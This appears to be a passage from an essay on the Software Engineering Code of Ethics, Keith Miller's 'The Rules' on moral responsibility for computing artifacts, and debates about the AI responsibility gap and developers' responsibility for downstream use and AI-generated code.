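The result is good evidence that reading the code quickly does not have a large effect. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because with around 50 professionals in each group, the study would usually have failed to detect an effect of one changed answer in ten. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants answered a questionnaire about what they would do, with no job or deadline at risk.

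The experiment didn't test the Software Engineering Code, which has more detailed clauses and puts the public first more explicitly than the code it tested. There is little reason to think that a quick look at 80 clauses would work better than a quick look at a shorter code. But Gotterbarn and Miller recommended practice on cases, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether that works. No comparable experiment on the Software Engineering Code seems to exist.

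Another finding fits their approach to teaching. Nineteen of the students recognised a case that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 was willing to write such software, while some of the other students were. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals may influence developers where a code does not. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways too, so the idea is promising but needs a further experiment before anyone relies on it.

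Later work has looked more at why codes have so little effect on practice. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues for teaching engineers to deliberate about ethics, and notes that some decisions, such as whether to build a product, belong to the company rather than its developers. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites studies that found codes gave practitioners too little guidance they could act on. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) treats it as an open question how far working professionals have adopted the ACM and IEEE codes.

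Lack of power may hinder engineers more than lack of guidance. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reviews earlier research in which engineers saw ethical problems but often couldn't address them, typically because the problems lay in how others would use the technology. Reviewers of the draft code had made a similar complaint in the 1990s. Most clauses won more than 90% approval in the 1997 ballot, but Gotterbarn noted at the time that various pressures kept engineers from doing what they agreed they should.

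### The code's standing in 2026

The societies do not appear to have revised the code since version 5.2. In November 2026 the IEEE Computer Society still displayed the text with its 1999 copyright notice. The announcement that made the code sound new (IEEE Computer Society, 2016) gave the same version number. The ACM lists the software engineering code among its policies, next to its general code, which it revised in 2018.

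The code is still an official document of both societies, and engineers can cite it as one. Its age matters less than one might expect because the task force refused to name particular techniques. Gotterbarn called it "a dynamic document" in 1999, but the societies have not revised it for more than a quarter of a century.

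## From the code to responsibility for AI, 2010 to 2026

The ACM and IEEE-CS left the code unchanged, but Miller kept working on the question of who should be held responsible for what software does. In 2010 he began a much shorter document on the subject, now known as The Rules.

### How The Rules began

On 3 and 4 March 2010, about 40 people attended a workshop on the ethics of "pervasive and autonomous" information technology. The Poynter Center for the Study of Ethics and American Institutions ran it with National Science Foundation funding. Davis, the philosopher who had drafted version 1 of the code, describes what followed in *The rules* (2011), written with Miller and Wolkenstein. The workshop's director, Ken Pimple, suggested a set of principles for this kind of technology. Miller thought that principles for computing in general had to come first, so he started writing some.

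Miller had called himself a "disciple" of Deborah Johnson, and he showed early drafts to her and to two other participants, Chuck Huff and Joe Herkert. By May the contributors included the philosophers James Moor and Helen Nissenbaum, both known for their work on computing. Miller sent version 19 to everyone who had attended the workshop, and in July he sent version 22 to 77 people.

Miller wrote the first draft of The Rules and took the job of coordinator, who collects suggestions, combines them into a new version and sends it to the people who have signed. His part in The Rules is therefore much clearer than his part in the code, though it is still hard to say who first thought of any one rule.

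The first version had two "principles", the second had three "rules", and version 27 has five. SEEPP had made the opposite change when it renamed Davis's rules as principles. Miller doesn't seem to have cared much about the label, since his list of *Invited Papers, Panels, Talks, Workshops, Demonstrations and Exhibits* includes a 2012 talk at Yale that calls The Rules "principles in disguise".

According to the university's summary of Miller's 2011 column, *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, 50 people had helped to write the document, including academics and IT professionals. In a later article with almost the same title, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) count over 50 signers from nine countries. That is a small number for a document addressed to everyone who uses computers, and the signers up to then understood computing much as developers do.

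### The five rules

The Rules apply to computing artifacts, which are made things that include a running program, from an application to a robot. They also refer to sociotechnical systems. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, customs, laws and institutions in which people use it. In version 27 the rules are, in substance:

1. Whoever designs, develops or deploys a computing artifact is morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with the others who make, deploy or knowingly use it.
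2. Sharing responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". One person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because more people become involved. Each person answers for what the artifact does after release, as far as that person could reasonably have foreseen it.
3. Anyone who knowingly uses an artifact is responsible for that use.
4. Nobody can make, deploy or use an artifact responsibly without a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical systems around it.
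5. People who make, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive its users, openly or by implication, about the artifact, its foreseeable effects or those systems.

Grodzinsky and colleagues apply the word "knowingly" in Rule 3 to attacks on financial companies that cut their ties with WikiLeaks in 2010. The attackers' software flooded the companies' websites with messages from many computers at once. Criminals usually install such software on other people's computers without the owners' knowledge, and Rule 3 does not hold those owners responsible. But WikiLeaks supporters chose to install it and hand over control of their machines, so they shared responsibility for the damage.

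"Foreseeable" matters even more, and it can apply broadly. The same article holds the developers of quantum computers morally responsible for the effects on society if their machines can break today's common encryption. People in the field have known about this problem for years, so it counts as foreseeable, though a developer might find that harsh.

### The Rules beside the code

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf contrast The Rules with codes of ethics in general, because The Rules belong to no organisation and users can sign them, but do not name the Software Engineering Code. The table below is therefore based on a comparison of the two texts, not on anything Miller wrote about them.

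| | Software Engineering Code | The Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Software engineers, including managers and students | Everyone who makes, deploys, promotes, evaluates or knowingly uses an artifact |
| Who backs it | The ACM and IEEE-CS | The people who sign it |
| What people answer for | Their own work (1.01), with a duty to disclose dangers they reasonably believe exist (1.04) | The artifact and its foreseeable effects |
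| Work that many people share | No general clause on how sharing affects responsibility | Sharing does not reduce anyone's responsibility |
| Deception | Engineers avoid it in all statements about software (1.06) | Makers, promoters and evaluators do not deceive users |
| People affected | The public interest comes first | Everyone takes account of the surrounding sociotechnical system |
| Conflicts between duties | The public interest is the final arbiter | No ranking |

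Some of this was in Miller's earlier work. He and Loui had argued in 2007 that sharing responsibility doesn't eliminate it. The 2012 article reuses his 1994 term "penumbra" for affected bystanders. Rule 5 takes up part of his 1996 paper on informed consent, though it calls only for honesty, not consent.

The biggest change is that the rules also cover users. In the Panama radiation accidents, technicians changed the way they entered data into a program. The code covers the engineers who wrote the program, while Rule 3 also covers the technicians.

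A manufacturer could quote Rule 3 by itself to blame an operator for an accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish found that the media and the public tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Under Rule 2, blaming the operator does not reduce the manufacturer's responsibility, but this only helps if people read the two rules together.

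The Rules are also much less specific than the code. An engineer under pressure to approve unsafe software can cite clause 1.03 of the code, and none of the Rules would be as useful.

### One system, three parties

Suppose a company builds a system that reads referral letters and ranks patients by urgency. A hospital installs it, and clerks book appointments from the ranking. The system keeps learning from the changes clerks make. Clerks tend to move up patients who phone to complain, so after a year the system favours the kind of patient who complains, and a seriously ill man who never phones waits too long.

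The company could not have foreseen this patient, but anyone who builds a system that learns from clerks' corrections can foresee that it will pick up the clerks' good and bad habits. Under Rule 4, the company should have made a reasonable effort to find out why clerks change the order. If its salespeople still tell hospitals that the ranking reflects medical need alone, they break Rule 5.

Rule 1 also applies to the hospital, because it deployed the system. The hospital let the system keep learning and could have checked its rankings against what later happened to patients. Rule 3 applies to the clerk, but she sees the list and not the reasons for it. She is responsible for what she could have noticed, such as an alarming letter near the bottom of the list.

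The Software Engineering Code covers the company's engineers and perhaps some of the hospital's technical staff. It doesn't cover the clerk or the salespeople, and it covers the hospital managers only if they manage software work.

Under Rule 2, neither the company nor the hospital can use the other's failure as an excuse, but the rule doesn't settle who should pay compensation or who deserves the most blame. A harder problem arises if nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the system would learn, because Rule 2 then makes nobody answerable for that effect. Somebody is still responsible for the artifact under Rule 1, but it is unclear what that responsibility amounts to when the harm was unforeseeable.

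### The responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they have control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operator knows from the manual what to expect, and so has control and takes on the responsibility. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible for the fault.

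A learning machine doesn't fit this arrangement because it changes its own rules during use. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its settings since installation and that no one could have predicted this. If the lift learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works and not a defect. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machines nobody has enough control to be responsible, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up these machines.

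The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders responded to similar difficulties in 2004 by widening the class of moral agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they separate accountability from responsibility. A dog can do good or harm, and its owner can correct it, although we don't hold it morally responsible. They argue that an artificial agent that interacts, adapts and acts on its own can similarly be morally accountable, and people can modify or delete it if it behaves badly. They see it as an advantage that we would no longer have to find a responsible human in every case.

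Miller had been writing about artificial moral agency since at least 2005, when he and Larson looked at it from the software developer's side in *Angels and artifacts*. In 2008 he co-wrote two replies to Floridi and Sanders.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) note that a user may see a machine that appears to make its own decisions, while the designer can see the table that controls it. They argue that a machine that can't modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if a machine can rewrite the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, they hold that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility".

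Changing "full" to "strong" is a small concession to the other side. A designer has less control over a machine that rewrites itself, and it is unclear from the word "strong" how much responsibility remains.

Johnson and Miller (2008) give the other reply in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, where they describe artificial agents as "tethered to humans". Johnson had argued in 2006 that computers have no mental states or freedom of their own, and that their purposes come from the people who design and use them. In her view, calling them moral agents draws attention away from those people. Miller seems to have kept this emphasis, judging by the title of his 2017 paper with Wolf and Grodzinsky, *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*.

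In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) disputes the common assumption that designed agents are like manipulated humans and so can't be responsible for what they do. He may be right, but if responsibility isn't zero-sum, as it isn't under Rule 2, a responsible machine would share responsibility with its designers without reducing theirs.

In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it seems to be the best reply to his argument and to answer much of it. The manufacturer decided to sell a lift that learns in use, and it chose how far to limit the learning and what to tell the buyer. It controlled these decisions even if it had no control over the lift on the day. The gap remains only where everyone took proper care and disclosed the risks, and harm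 followed anyway. Such accidents happen with ordinary machines too, though learning machines may well make them more common.

### Responsibility for downstream use

Downstream use is what other people do with software after its release, sometimes for purposes its makers never planned. In *When AI Moves Downstream* (2023), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf revisit a method for judging how responsible developers are for such use. They offer two models. Under the fixed history model, developers have only limited responsibility for later uses. For example, someone who writes a good compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, has little responsibility for the programs people make with it. Under the chained history model, responsibility extends back to the developers, as with software that matches a tiny DNA sample of unknown origin against samples from known people.

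Features of the software decide which model fits. For AI, the article reaches these results:

- Closeness to the hardware doesn't apply.
- Risk favours the chained model, because AI changes as it takes in new information.
- Sensitivity of the data favours the chained model, because developers choose the training data.
- Control over future users favours the chained model, because developers usually have very little of it.
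- General purpose favours the fixed model.

Most of the features therefore support holding AI developers responsible. But the article does not weight the features, so a reader who considers general purpose the most important feature could reach the opposite conclusion.

Under the item on control, less control means more responsibility, whereas for Matthias it means less. They differ because Matthias looks at the machine in operation, while Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf look at the decision to release it. A developer who can't choose the users has more reason to think about the worst of them beforehand. The article applies this to open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. Some developers of an open-source deepfake tool had told researchers that their licence stopped them from controlling its use, or that ethics was up to the user. Grodzinsky and colleagues reject these excuses.

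The article softens the model in one respect. It accepts, for some cases, the philosopher Trystan Goetze's suggestion that developers can be "morally entangled" with harm from their software, much as parents are with what their children do, without being to blame for it. One such case is a contributor to an open-source machine learning project that someone else puts to a harmful use. The article doesn't accept this for a person who writes software to hijack heart pacemakers. For systems that learn, developers have a duty to anticipate problems and reduce the risks before release, and those who neglect this duty are more directly accountable.

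On large language models, the article considers the objection that GPT models are general-purpose tools and collect no private data, which would favour the fixed model. It replies that a collection of text can do harm even if no single item is sensitive. Developers who took their text from the web chose whose language the model would learn, and risked leaving out people society already marginalises. Selecting training data is "a sort of programming", so developers should answer for it as they would for code. This seems right for bias, which one can trace at least partly to the data. It is less useful when a user asks a model for help with something harmful, because the developers' choices about testing and safeguards then matter as much as the data.

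The article ends by discussing a fault in ChatGPT in March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a bug in an open-source library caused it and that "we feel awful about this". Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf interpret this as meaning that he feels awful but not responsible. That is a little harsh, because his post begins "we had a significant issue". Under The Rules, OpenAI shares responsibility with the people who wrote the library because it deployed the library in its product.

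### The 2018 ACM Code

Miller also took part in revising the ACM's code for all computing professionals, which had not been updated since 1992. He and four others wrote an article on the revision (Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues, 2017, in *ACM Code of Ethics*), and in June 2020 he moderated an ACM talk on the finished code by Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf. As with the Software Engineering Code, his part in the revision doesn't establish that any particular wording is his.

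Unlike the older code, the 2018 ACM Code deals directly with machine learning. Principle 2.5 calls for extraordinary care in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If professionals can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. Unpredictability, which Matthias treated as a reason why nobody is responsible, therefore adds to professionals' duties under this code.

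Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024), in *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, go further and argue that a code can reduce or even eliminate the gap. This is their argument, not Miller's. They rely on the 2018 ACM Code and mention the Software Engineering Code only as history.

They complain that the debate about the gap concerns "negative responsibility", or finding someone to blame afterwards. They prefer what the philosopher John Ladd called positive responsibility, the duty to think beforehand about how one's work may affect others. Gotterbarn had illustrated the difference in 2001 with a programmer who wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. The programmer solved the problem as given but never considered that someone might be underneath, and the device crushed a patient. A developer who accepts positive responsibility considers such dangers whether or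 not anyone could later be blamed.

Their evidence comes from police intelligence systems that one of them helped develop. The designers tagged every piece of data with its reliability and kept logs of which user made each change. These are good measures, and the logs would also help establish blame.

The argument shows how developers can prevent some of the harms that people worry about, but not who should answer for the harm a careful developer's system does anyway, which was Matthias's question. It also assumes that developers will act on the code, although McNamara and colleagues found no sign that reading the ACM's earlier code changed developers' decisions. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI leaves no gap in culpability but does leave gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Active responsibility is close to what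 Gotterbarn and Wolf call positive responsibility, so if Khomkhunsorn is right, one of the gaps is in the duty to prevent harm. A code can make people aware of that duty, but it can't give them the time or authority to carry it out.

### Software that AI writes

The Software Engineering Code has no clause about programs that an AI system writes. Its general clauses still apply to engineers who use such programs, though what follows is an interpretation of the text, not a position Miller has taken.

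Clause 1.01 makes engineers responsible for "their own work". This should include generated code, since the engineer chose the tool, gave it the task and accepted the result. Even if an engineer argues that generated code is not their own, clause 1.03 still requires a well-founded belief that the software is safe, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The belief is harder to form when the code is generated, however. People who write a program themselves usually know why each part is there. Otherwise they have to find out by reading and testing, and generated code may arrive faster than they can read it. If they rely on testing alone, Miller's 1992 formula has the same limits as for any other program. It depends on the tests resembling real use, so an engineer who lets the same system write both the program and its tests needs some other reason to think the tests do.

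The maker of the AI system also bears some responsibility. A compiler's maker has little responsibility for other people's programs because a compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made. A system that writes software makes many of those decisions itself, so the chained history model seems to fit better than the comparison to a compiler that the system's maker might offer. Under Rule 2, the maker's share would not reduce that of the engineer who approves the program.
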